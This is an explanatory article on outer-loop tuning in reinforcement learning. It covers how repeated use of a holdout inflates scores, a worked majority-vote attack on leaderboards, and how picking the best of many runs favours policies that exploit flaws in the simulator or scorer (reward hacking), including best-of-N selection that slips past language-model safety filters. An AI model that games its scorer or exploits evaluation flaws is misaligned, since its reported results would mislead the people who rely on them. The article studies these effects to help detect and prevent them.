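# Outer-loop tuning and the selection of policies that exploit their evaluation environment

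## What outer-loop tuning is and the two ways its scores can mislead

Outer-loop tuning means training a machine-learning system many times under different settings, scoring each result, and using the scores to choose what to try next. Most work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, is done this way, usually in a computer simulation. Tuning finds better designs, but it can also find systems that score well for the wrong reason. For example, after researchers heavily tuned the training of a simulated cheetah, it rolled along instead of running. Statisticians know a similar problem, in which an analyst who keeps checking models against the same test data may end up with one that fits chance patterns in that data.

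### An ordinary project

Training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns what a robot or game character observes into an action. The rule is normally a neural network. The policy acts inside a *simulator*, which *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which actions have no real consequences. A simulated robot that falls breaks nothing, and the researcher can reset or copy it at will. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns at each step, and training adjusts the network to increase the total.

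*Hyperparameters* are the settings someone chooses before training starts. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) lists many, including the step size (how far each update moves the network) and the network's depth. A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and so determines the chance events of a run, such as the network's initial weights or the positions of obstacles. Two runs with identical hyperparameters but different seeds can produce very different results. Patterson and colleagues compare them to two rats of the same subspecies in the same maze.

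Suppose a team wants a four-legged robot to carry a parcel across a cluttered room. It writes a reward that adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions, then trains a policy. It scores the policy on fifty simulated episodes with seeds that are never used in training, and the parcel crosses the finish line in 31 of them. The robot seems to hesitate near chairs, so the team halves the collision penalty, trains again and gets 36. A larger network gets 33, so the team drops it. After forty more attempts, the best policy succeeds in 46 of the 50 episodes, and the team reports a success rate of 92%.

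Each attempt uses one *configuration*, a complete choice of hyperparameters, reward, algorithm and seed. The *inner loop* trains one policy under one configuration, and the *outer loop* uses the scores to search over configurations. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) counts the inner loop in environment timesteps and the outer loop in trials.

Published research follows much the same routine. Vandergrift and colleagues describe it for Rainbow, a game-playing algorithm with 25 hyperparameters. The researcher makes a copy of the simulator for each sensitive hyperparameter, tries each value in its range for a million steps, keeps the best one, and then evaluates the combination of best values in a new copy. The researcher can discard all the other runs only because they took place in a simulator. If a water company tried forty controllers on a working treatment plant,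 all forty would affect the plant.

### How the search optimises the score

The team's fifty episodes are a *holdout*, meaning data, episodes or tasks used only to score the result and never for training. The team still optimised for them, because it decided forty times what to keep and what to change based on how the policies did on them.

This can happen without any training. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) froze the network of a finished navigation policy for a simulated quadruped and added a filter that corrects commands leading towards an obstacle. They tried five settings of the filter on the same obstacle densities that produce the final score and reported the best, which raised the score from 87.54 to 92.43. They note that their error margin of ±0.69 does not account for picking the best of five settings. Trying five settings probably inflates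 the gain only a little, but trying hundreds might inflate it more.

Patterson and colleagues call the effect maximisation bias: on average, the highest of several measured scores is at least as high as the best configuration's true average, and usually higher. The size of the effect is easy to underrate. If all forty of the team's configurations had a true success rate of 84%, each would have about an 8% chance of getting 46 or more out of 50. The chance that at least one of them did so would be about 97%, assuming that their luck is independent. (On shared episodes it is partly common to all of them, which lowers the figure.)

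The team did not work from a fixed list of forty configurations, which would at least have permitted a standard statistical correction. It halved the collision penalty because of the first score, and each later choice depended on the scores before it. This is *adaptive reuse*, which means scoring on the same holdout again after earlier scores have shaped what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example. They explain that a holdout score is a valid estimate because the model is independent of the holdout data, and that adaptive reuse destroys this independence. Much of the reuse also goes unrecorded. Patterson and colleagues describe a "designer's curse," in which the inventor of an algorithm has spent months trying versions of it and discarding the environments where it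 did badly, and nobody has counted those trials.

Software has run parts of the outer loop for years. AutoML programs at Google, Microsoft and elsewhere vary designs and settings, mostly at random or by evolutionary rules (Fortune, 2026). In the newer systems, a language-model agent reads the results, forms a hypothesis and edits the code. In autoresearch, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent trains a language model for about five minutes, keeps its change if the validation loss improves and reverts it if not. VentureBeat reports 126 such experiments in one night and about 700 changes in two days. At that pace, the parcel team's forty attempts would take under four hours. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), humans choose no trials once the search has begun.

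Outer-loop tuning is also used with simulated robots. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude run more than 70 experiments training a quadruped to walk over rough ground. They set the broad goals, and Claude read the logs, changed the reward weights, stopped bad runs and picked the next batch.

An evaluation hidden from the inner loop can still influence the search through the outer loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose inner loop is a research agent that improves code and whose outer loop rewrites that agent. The inner agent receives only public scores. The outer loop grades each version on private data and keeps a rewrite only if the private grade goes up, and the model that proposes the next rewrite can read all the earlier grades.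 Over 99 proposed rewrites, the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had played no part in the search, rather than this rise, to assess whether the agent had improved beyond the selection tasks.

### Exploits

An *exploit* is behaviour that scores highly because of a flaw in the simulator, reward or scorer, without doing the intended task. (The Interconnects blog post *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* uses the word more loosely, for any solution with unintended behaviour, and many AI researchers say "reward hacking".) Khandelwal and Gupta's project came close to one when a family of policies stood still and so survived most episodes without a fall. If survival had been the only score, these policies would have looked excellent. Claude also had figures for progress over the terrain, which stayed at zero, and moved its effort to another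 kind of policy.

Whether a behaviour is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted, and the score does not record that. To identify an exploit, somebody has to watch the robot or measure something else.

### The sampling gap and the validity gap

A reported score can exceed the performance that people care about in two separate ways. The *sampling gap* is the score on the episodes tested, minus the expected score on fresh episodes from the same simulator. The *validity gap* is the expected score in the simulator, minus performance on the task that the simulator stands for. Together they make up the whole difference:

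reported score − intended performance = sampling gap + validity gap

In the parcel example, the scorer counts a success when the parcel crosses the finish line. The team's highest-scoring policy, A, has learned to sometimes throw the parcel across, while the runner-up, B, always carries it. The team now runs both policies on 5,000 new simulated episodes, enough to estimate the expected score to within about one percentage point. It then runs them on a physical robot, where a parcel counts only if it arrives on the robot's back.

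| | Policy A (sometimes throws) | Policy B (always carries) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 50 reused episodes | 92% | 88% |
| Score on 5,000 fresh episodes | 84% | 82% |
| Parcels delivered by the physical robot | 54% | 78% |
| Sampling gap | 8 points | 6 points |
| Validity gap | 30 points | 4 points |

The fresh episodes show that 8 points of A's score were luck, and a team that reported 84% would have closed the sampling gap. But A still beats B, because a thrown parcel crosses the line in a fresh episode just as it does in an old one. Five million episodes would give the same ranking. Repairing the scorer so that throws no longer count would fix this problem, but it would not remove the luck from a score on fifty reused episodes.

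A validity gap can arise without an exploit. Policy B loses 4 points on the physical robot only because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Of the 30 points that policy A loses, 24 might come from throws and 6 from the floor. A large validity gap is therefore a reason to look for an exploit, but not proof of one.

The scores being subtracted must also be on the same scale. In Khandelwal and Gupta's experiments, a configuration with heavier weights on the tracking terms raised total reward from 153.4 to 174.1, but the robot's error in following speed commands also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282. Most of the extra reward came from the heavier weights. Comparing totals across configurations with different rewards therefore measures neither gap.

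Testing policies on fresh episodes can expose tuning to particular seeds, but not exploitation of scorer quirks that are the same on every seed. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the winning entry in a 2026 robot contest. The entrants' policies performed eight two-armed tasks in a simulator, on fifty published seeds per task, and the top three scored 0.987, 0.987 and 0.986. The organisers then ran all three on 1,000 unpublished seeds per task and got 0.988, 0.978 and 0.982. The largest drop, 0.009, need not mean that anyone had tuned to the published seeds, which the rules forbade, because a fifty-seed score at this level varies by about 0.005 by chance. The scorer also had quirks that were the same on every seed. For example, an episode ended at the first successful step, so a tray that rose 2.3 centimetres for a single frame counted as lifted. Nothing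 in Larchenko's account suggests that an entrant exploited this, but if one had, the exploit would have worked just as well on the new seeds.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a related split for image classifiers. They collected new test images and divided the change in accuracy into an adaptivity gap (between the old test set and the source it came from), a distribution gap (between the old source and the new one) and ordinary sampling error in the new set. Their adaptivity gap corresponds to the sampling gap. Their distribution gap differs from the validity gap because it compares two sources of test images, neither of which need resemble the job the classifier is meant to do.

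The two gaps can be hard to tell apart. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an AI-run research loop in which new candidates reached record development scores without changing results on the external target. The system responded by counting a high development score against a candidate. Either overfitting to a small development set or a development score that measured the wrong thing could explain why only the development score rose.

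### What the evidence would have to show

Suppose the outer loop tries *n* configurations and keeps the policy with the highest score, and *p*(*n*) is the probability that this policy is an exploit. Then *p*(1) is the base rate, the chance that a single ordinary run produces an exploit. The question is whether *p*(*n*) rises with *n* when the simulator, the scorer and the amount of training per run are fixed.

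*p*(*n*) could rise because exploits occasionally turn up among the runs and outscore the honest policies when they do. It could also rise because the scores steer the search towards settings, such as a low collision penalty, under which exploits are common. It could fall if the best honest policy scores higher than any exploit, because a long enough search will find that policy. Intended performance may improve even while *p*(*n*) rises, so evidence that tuning helps on average does not show whether *p*(*n*) rises.

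Theory can establish the conditions under which *p*(*n*) must rise, but not how often real simulators meet them. Field studies of reused benchmarks come closest to measuring how years of adaptive reuse affect the sampling gap. They mostly compare an old test set with a new one built by the same procedure, so they can't reveal a flaw in the procedure that affects both sets.

Only controlled experiments can trace *p*(*n*) directly, because they can vary the amount of search while holding everything else fixed. They need a second measure that does not share the scorer's flaws. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides one for coding agents. Its visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while its hidden tests check the same features in combination. The experimenters record the difference between the two scores at each step of the search. Adding more tests of individual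 features would narrow only the sampling gap.

A case report can prove that a particular search ended in an exploit, but it seldom gives the number of similar searches that did not, so it can't show how often exploits occur. People are also more likely to report exploits, such as a simulated cheetah that rolls instead of running, than ordinary successes. Testing safeguards can help identify the cause. If exploits become rarer when the holdout is better protected, overfitting to the tested episodes was part of the cause. Overfitting was not the main cause if the exploits persist until someone repairs the scorer.

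## Theory: how repeated queries overfit a fixed holdout

Learning theorists have worked out how large the sampling gap can get when somebody scores many models on the same holdout. Most of their results concern classifiers, which attach a label to each example, because a classifier's score is just the share of labels it gets right. The same mathematics covers a policy's success rate on a fixed set of episodes. Let *n* be the number of examples in the holdout and *k* the number of models scored on it. (In *p*(*n*), *n* counted configurations.)

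### A list of models fixed in advance

Suppose a team writes down *k* models before anyone draws the holdout. Take one of them. It gets each example either right or wrong, and the examples are independent draws from the same source, so its score is an average of *n* independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how often the score strays from the model's true accuracy by more than some amount ε:

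P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²*n*)

With 10,000 examples, the chance of an error above two percentage points is less than 0.07%.

The team has *k* scores, and any of them might be the unlucky one. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*), which is the bound that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give for the fixed case. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives an error that all *k* scores respect with 95% probability:

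ε = √( ln(40*k*) / 2*n* )

For 10,000 examples this comes to 1.4 points for a single model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. The error is of order √(ln *k* / *n*), so it grows very slowly with the number of models, *k*. The models need not be independent, so the same bound applies to a thousand near-copies as to a thousand unrelated designs.

The size of the holdout matters much more than the number of policies tested on it. With the parcel team's fifty episodes, the same formula allows an error of up to 19 points for one policy and 27 points for forty, so most of the uncertainty was there before the team tuned anything.

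### Where the proof fails

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model is fixed and the examples are drawn at random. If the team designs model 2 after seeing model 1's score, model 2 depends on which examples landed in the holdout, because that score depends on them. Model 2's successes and failures on those examples are then no longer independent draws whose average is its true accuracy, so the inequality doesn't apply.

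The union bound can't help, because it only adds up probabilities that must first come from Hoeffding's inequality. There is also no longer a fixed list of *k* models to add over, since a different holdout would have given a different first score and led the team to try something else.

A failed proof does not show that the error actually grows. To show that, someone has to construct a sequence of models whose holdout scores differ greatly from their true performance.

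### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt described an attack on competitions like those on Kaggle, where entrants submit lists of predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows each list's score on hidden labels. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden labels, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, so every method has a true accuracy of 50%. The attacker knows nothing about the labels and submits 1,000 lists of random guesses.

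1. The number of correct labels in one list behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses. It averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ¼) = 50. The scores therefore scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point.

2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the middle. The best single list thus scores about 50 + 3.24 × 0.5 = 51.6%. That is within the 2.3 points that the fixed-list bound allows.

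3. The attacker reverses every list that scored below half, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. A list that scored 49.7% now scores 50.3%. The average distance of a bell curve from its middle is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which here is 0.4 points. So the 1,000 lists now score 50.4% on average, and on any one hidden label each list is right with probability 0.504.

4. For each label, the attacker takes a majority vote of the 1,000 lists. The right answer gets 504 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼) = 15.8. It loses only if it falls more than 4 votes below its average, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A bell curve stays above that point about 60% of the time.

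The vote therefore scores about 60% on the holdout but 50% on new coin tosses, so the sampling gap is 10 points. To find a single list that scores 60%, the attacker would have needed to try about 10⁸⁹ lists.

Repeating the calculation for other numbers of lists shows how differently the two strategies grow:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
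| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

As long as *k* stays well below *n*, the vote's excess is close to √(*k*/*n*)/π, so using a hundred times as many lists makes the excess about ten times larger.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the losing lists instead of reversing them. That leaves about 500 voters and a score of about 57% in this example, but the excess over 50% still grows like √(*k*/*n*). They simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the leaderboard score. That score climbed steadily, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, which works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

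The attacker could have written down all 1,000 lists beforehand, and the fixed-list bound holds for every one of them. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, and that one adaptive step is enough to combine the small amounts of luck in the 1,000 lists. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) notes that only the last submission is adaptive in a refined version of the attack, which weights each vote by its list's score.

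### How ordinary tuning can accumulate luck

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that is closer to ordinary tuning than submitting random guesses is. An analyst has *n* samples with *d* numerical attributes, all pure noise, and combines the attributes, giving each one the sign of its sample average. The combination's true average is zero, but on the samples used to build it, the average is √(2/π) × √(*d*/*n*) standard deviations, the same rate as for the majority vote.

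These are averages of ordinary numbers rather than of right and wrong answers, so the example also applies to the returns (total rewards) of episodes. Suppose a team tries forty design changes, none of which has any effect on average. Each change still alters the return on any given seed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the effects of different changes add up. The team tests every change on the same fifty seeds, keeps it if the average return rises and reverts it if not, much as Karpathy's autoresearch does with validation loss.

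The measured effect of a useless change has a standard deviation of 10/√50, or 1.4 points. About half of the changes look helpful and are kept, and the rest are reverted, so each test adds an average of 0.56 points to the score. After forty tests the score has risen by about 23 points, but the expected return on fresh seeds is unchanged. If the team had instead tested the forty changes separately and adopted only the best one, the illusory gain would have been about 3 points.

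This argument depends heavily on the assumption that effects add up. Retraining a neural network after a small change may alter which seeds it succeeds on. If the new set is unrelated to the old one, luck from earlier rounds disappears, and the team ends up with roughly the best of forty independent draws, whose luck grows only like √(ln *k* / *n*). Luck builds up when each version keeps its predecessor's successes on particular seeds. That seems more likely when someone adjusts a filter around a frozen policy, as Zhang and colleagues did with their quadruped, than when someone trains from scratch each time.

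### Hardness results

Instead of reporting exact scores, whoever keeps the holdout could round them, add random noise or refuse to answer some queries. In the same paper, Dwork and colleagues proved that suitable noise lets *n* examples support roughly *n*² adaptive queries, whereas exact scores can become useless after roughly *n* queries. Two later papers showed that no efficient method can do much better against every possible analyst.

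Both papers study statistical queries, which are requests for the fraction of a population that has some property, such as being labeled correctly by a given classifier. The keeper holds *n* random samples and must answer each query to within a small fixed error. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient keeper can accurately answer about *n*³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this to the order of *n*², which matches the number a keeper can answer by adding noise. If the queries are fixed in advance, plain sample averages stay accurate for a number of queries almost exponential in *n*.

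In both proofs the analyst works out which samples the keeper holds by using a fingerprinting code, a tool computer scientists invented to trace pirated films. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that if several customers splice their copies together, the marks in the result still identify at least one of them. In the proofs, data points take the place of customers, and the keeper's answers take the place of the spliced copy. Hardt and Ullman's analyst uses about *n*² queries to identify one sample, excludes it from later queries, and repeats this about *n* times. Once the analyst knows nearly all the samples, it can easily write a query on which they misrepresent the population. Steinke and Ullman reduced the total from about *n*³ queries to about *n*² by using a code that identifies the samples one after another in a single run of queries.

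The results rest on strong assumptions about the analyst and the data:

- The analyst wants the keeper to fail.
- The analyst knows the population from which the samples come, and has planted encryption keys in it. The queries are encrypted so that the keeper can read them only at the points it holds.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them.
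- The number of possible data points grows faster than any power of *n*. Otherwise, a large enough sample would resemble the whole population and could answer everything.

If the data have very many dimensions (on the order of *n*² in Steinke and Ullman's version), the cryptographic assumption is unnecessary, and even a keeper with unlimited computing power fails.

It makes sense to assume a hostile analyst when designing a safeguard because, as *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) notes, a method that stays accurate against an adversary stays accurate against anyone. This reasoning does not extend to the hardness results. They show that some analyst could defeat every efficient keeper of the holdout, but an engineer adjusting a collision penalty is not such an analyst.

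In *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) object particularly to the second assumption, because an analyst who already knows the population has little need to ask about it. They split the adversary in two: a sampler who chooses the population, and an analyst who receives no information from the sampler. The *n*² limit still holds, but the proof now needs public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message and only the holder of a secret key can read it. The analyst first asks for the public key one bit at a time, then encrypts its queries as before. Nissim and colleagues also prove that if the analyst starts without knowing the population, attacks built this way can't defeat a keeper with unlimited computing power. It is still unknown whether some slow method could answer far more than *n*² queries from such an analyst.

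### Few bits, little overfitting

The fixed-list proof can be repaired by counting what the search learned from the holdout, an argument that Dwork and colleagues set out in their paper on holdout reuse. Suppose that everything the search took from the holdout fits into *b* bits. There are only 2^*b* strings of *b* bits. Given any one string, the search would end at a particular model, and anyone with the training data and the search procedure could work out which one without looking at the holdout. (If the procedure uses random numbers, fix those first.) So there is a list of at most 2^*b* possible final models, and it exists before anyone draws the holdout. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to that list, with 2^*b* in place of *k*:

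ε = √( (*b* ln 2 + ln 40) / 2*n* )

If the final result depends on *b* bits of information from a holdout of *n* examples, the error in its holdout estimate is of order √(*b*/*n*). Adaptive search is therefore safe when *b* is small relative to *n*, however many evaluations it uses.

The majority-vote attack used only whether each score was above half, which is one bit per score, so *b* is 1,000. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives a ceiling of 18.7 points, and the attack gained 10. No attack using 1,000 bits could have doubled that gain, except on the unlucky 5% of holdouts. An attacker who uses exact scores gets more than one bit from each, since a score can take *n* + 1 different values. The ceiling is then of order √(*k* ln *n* / *n*), so √(*k*/*n*) is the right rate of growth up to a logarithmic factor.

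The formula also covers ordinary tuning. Choosing the best of forty fixed configurations uses 5.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of forty, and the formula reduces to the fixed-list bound. Forty decisions to keep or revert a change use at most 40 bits. The resulting error is at most 5.6 points on a holdout of 5,000 episodes. On fifty episodes the bound is 56 points, which is almost no guarantee.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, used the argument to quantify overfitting to ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that researchers have reused since 2012. They asked how short a description of the final model could be, because nobody can reconstruct everything that thousands of teams learned from the test scores. The description is written for an imagined referee who knew everything about the field up to the day the test set was created and has been asleep since. It can say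 "train with momentum 0.9" without explanation, because momentum is older than ImageNet, but it must explain batch normalisation in full, because that method is newer and may have become popular because it raised scores on benchmarks like this one.

For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, the description came to between 426 and 1,032 bits. The lower figure counts English at one bit per character and assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, an earlier model whose design may be independent of the 2012 test data. The model's measured error was 4.49%, counting an image as wrong only if the correct label was not among the model's five best guesses. With 50,000 test images, the true error could be at most 7.39% for the shorter description and 9.49% for the longer one. These limits are useful, but the higher one still allows a true error about twice the measured one.

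AI research agents make it possible to enforce the limit as well as estimate it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told an agent only whether each new model beat its best so far, a rule modelled on Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard. Most answers are "no", so relatively few sequences of answers are possible. An agent with 50 submissions can reach its seventh improvement in about 14 million ways, which take 24 bits to tell apart. On 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin of error was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh.

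They also compressed what an agent had discovered into a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a second agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set. The second agent largely matched the first one's results, which is good evidence that the successful strategies were simple. The formal guarantee is weak, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the ceiling for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples is about 20 points, because the calculation counts every string of tokens, including gibberish, as a message the agent might have sent.

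### Worst cases and typical cases

None of these results predicts how much a typical project overfits. The upper bounds limit how much any search can overfit, except with small probability, and the attacks prove that some searches come close to that limit. The theory does not indicate where below the limit a real project is likely to fall. Putting a project's *k* and *n* into √(*k*/*n*) therefore does not give an estimate of its sampling gap.

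Even deliberate attacks can overfit much less than the coin-toss example. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, with 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels, starting from the predictions of a model that was already about 75% accurate. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries. The coin-toss attack gained 10 points with the same ratio of queries to examples, one to ten. Part of the difference comes from the number of labels. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for an attacker with no prior knowledge, getting the same excess with *m* possible labels takes at least on the order of *m* times as many queries as with two. The ImageNet attacker could reduce this disadvantage by considering only the two most likely labels for each image. Feldman and colleagues suspect that an honest researcher is unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident. Field studies of reused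 benchmarks have mostly found less overfitting than the worst case allows.

### Fixed episodes and fresh ones

For agents, *n* is the number of fixed seeds, levels or tasks in the evaluation, not the number of time steps, since the steps of one episode depend on each other. If the team cares about performance on new levels, running a policy a hundred times on each of twenty levels still gives an *n* of 20, not 2,000, because the repeats only average out chance events within a level. The formulas also assume scores between 0 and 1, so for returns that range over 500 points, every error is 500 times as large.

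If the team wants to judge a configuration rather than one policy trained under it, the number of training runs also limits the accuracy, because results vary between training seeds.

The theory applies to agents whenever a team repeatedly evaluates them on the same episodes. This is normal in contests with published seeds, benchmarks of hand-written coding tasks, games with a fixed set of levels, and trials on physical robots, where every episode takes time and hardware.

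Many simulators can produce new episodes with very little effort, which largely removes the problem. If the team draws new seeds after it has finished a policy, the policy can't depend on them, however many earlier scores shaped its design. Hoeffding's inequality holds again, and the error across all *k* evaluations returns to √(ln *k* / *n*). Dwork and colleagues call collecting fresh data the "textbook" advice, but note that it is often impractical because the data needed grows in proportion to the number of analyses. That is a serious obstacle in a study of patients, but the parcel team would only need to simulate 2,000 episodes instead of 50.

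Maximisation bias also affects scores from fresh episodes, so the team needs to run the winner of forty evaluations on another batch of new episodes before reporting a figure. Reusing seeds can make comparisons more reliable, because running two policies on the same episodes cancels some of the random variation. Teams can keep that benefit by drawing a new set of seeds for each comparison and running both policies on it.

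A new seed changes only the parts of the environment that the seed controls. Suppose the parcel simulator contains twelve hand-built rooms, and the seed decides where the chairs go. Testing on new seeds will reveal whether a policy has overfit to particular chair arrangements, but not whether it has overfit to the twelve rooms. More compute won't add rooms, because someone has to build each one by hand.

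The "true accuracy" in all these theorems is the expected score under the same simulator and scorer, so none of them bounds the validity gap. Even a strict limit on bits would allow the parcel-throwing policy, because "throw the parcel when the line is close" takes very few bits to describe.

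## Theory: how choosing the best run favours exploits

Even if the parcel team scores every policy on enough fresh episodes that luck no longer matters, it keeps the highest-scoring one. The more runs it chooses from, the more likely it is that one of them has found an exploit.

### The simplest model

Suppose that a share *p* of configurations would produce an exploit, and that every exploit outscores every honest policy. The team draws *k* configurations at random, trains a policy under each and keeps the best. A single run avoids an exploit with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent runs all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If even one run produces an exploit, the team keeps an exploit. Therefore

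P(the kept policy is an exploit) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

(This is the *p*(*n*) of the opening section, with *k* in place of *n*, and *p* is the base rate *p*(1).)

If each run has the same chance *p* = 0.5% of producing an exploit, the probability that at least one does is 5% for 10 runs, 18% for 40, 78% for 300 and 99% for 1,000. This probability reaches 1 − δ within (1/*p*) ln(1/δ) runs, which is about 600 for 95%.

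Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove the same formula for a language model that writes many answers. A filter removes the answers it classes as unsafe, and a second model, the scorer, picks the best of the rest. In their construction, the average errors of the filter and the scorer shrink towards zero as the unsafe answers that pass the filter become rarer. Even so, drawing a few times 1/*p* answers makes an unsafe pick nearly certain. A scorer can therefore look almost perfect on typical runs but be wrong about the run the team keeps.

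The formula assumes that *p* is known and that runs are independent. In practice all the runs share one simulator, which may or may not have a flaw they can exploit. Suppose one simulator in ten has such a flaw, 5% of configurations produce a policy that exploits it there, and the other nine simulators have none. The average *p* is again 0.5%, but across all projects the chance of ending with an exploit never exceeds 10%, however many runs each project does. For projects with a flawed simulator, the chance reaches 99% after 100 runs.

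### When exploits score only slightly higher

An exploit with a small lead has to compete with the best honest runs, and these also get better as *k* grows. Suppose honest policies' scores follow a bell curve, and exploits' scores follow a bell curve of the same width, centred higher. With *p* = 0.5%, the chance that the best run is an exploit depends heavily on the size of the lead, here in standard deviations (SD):

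| Runs | Exploits always higher | Lead of 4 SD | Lead of 2 SD | Lead of 1 SD | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 78% | 72% | 26% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 43% | 8% | 0.5% |

The best of *k* draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 ln *k*) standard deviations above the mean, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses. For 1,000 draws, this bound is 3.7 and the actual average is 3.2. About five of the 1,000 runs are exploits. If exploits score one standard deviation higher on average than other runs, the best of those five typically reaches only 2.2.

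Exploits can also win with a lower average score, if their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied the choice among a language model's answers to questions with checkable solutions. If correct and incorrect answers both have bell-curve scores, the group with the wider curve eventually supplies the winner, whatever the averages. They put the crossover at roughly

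exp( (difference in averages)² / 2(difference in SDs)² )

draws. For honest policies that average 80 points with an SD of 3, and exploits that average 74 with an SD of 5, this gives about 90 runs. However, the estimate ignores how common each group is. If only 0.5% of runs are exploits, the crossover in this example moves to millions of runs, so a wider spread probably matters only where exploits are already common.

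A success rate cannot exceed 100%, unlike a score drawn from a bell curve, which has no upper limit. If honest policies also reach 100%, an exploit can only tie with them. The *p* in the simple formula should therefore count only exploits that score higher than any honest policy the search could find.

Selecting the highest-scoring output can improve true performance when there are few draws and reduce it when there are many. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The rarest has a probability of 0.5% and the highest score, but a true value of 0.1. Another has a middling score and a true value of 0.9. A single random draw has an average true value of 0.31. The highest-scoring of eight draws averages 0.68, because selection usually picks the output with a true value of 0.9. The average falls to 0.17 with 300 draws and 0.10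 with 1,000, by which point selection nearly always picks the rarest output.

Yano and colleagues and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) both list four possible curves: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and steady decline. For Yano and colleagues, whether the curve first rises or falls depends on whether a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one. How it ends depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the more extreme high scores. A trend over the first few dozen runs is therefore weak evidence about what happens after a thousand.

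### When the search changes *p*

Outer loops use earlier scores to move towards promising regions, where *p* may be different. If run *i* produces an exploit with probability *p*ᵢ, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

Suppose the parcel team tries 50 random configurations with *p* = 0.5%. Scores are best where the collision penalty is low, because honest policies move faster there, so the team spends its next 50 runs in that region. If a low penalty also makes throwing easier to learn and raises *p* to 5%, the chance of ending with an exploit is 94%, compared with 39% for 100 random runs. If *p* were instead 0.05% in that region, the chance would be 24%. Concentrating the search therefore favours exploits only if the settings that raise scores also make exploits more common.

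The risk grows once an exploit has appeared, because many search programs build new candidates from their best old ones. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes AIRA₂, a system that automates machine-learning research by evolution. AIRA₂ chooses the parent of each new experiment by rank and strongly favours the top ranks, so an exploit in first place could shape many later experiments. Akhbari adds that the total number of candidates evaluated is what matters in such a search. Spreading the same number over more generations may not reduce the risk.

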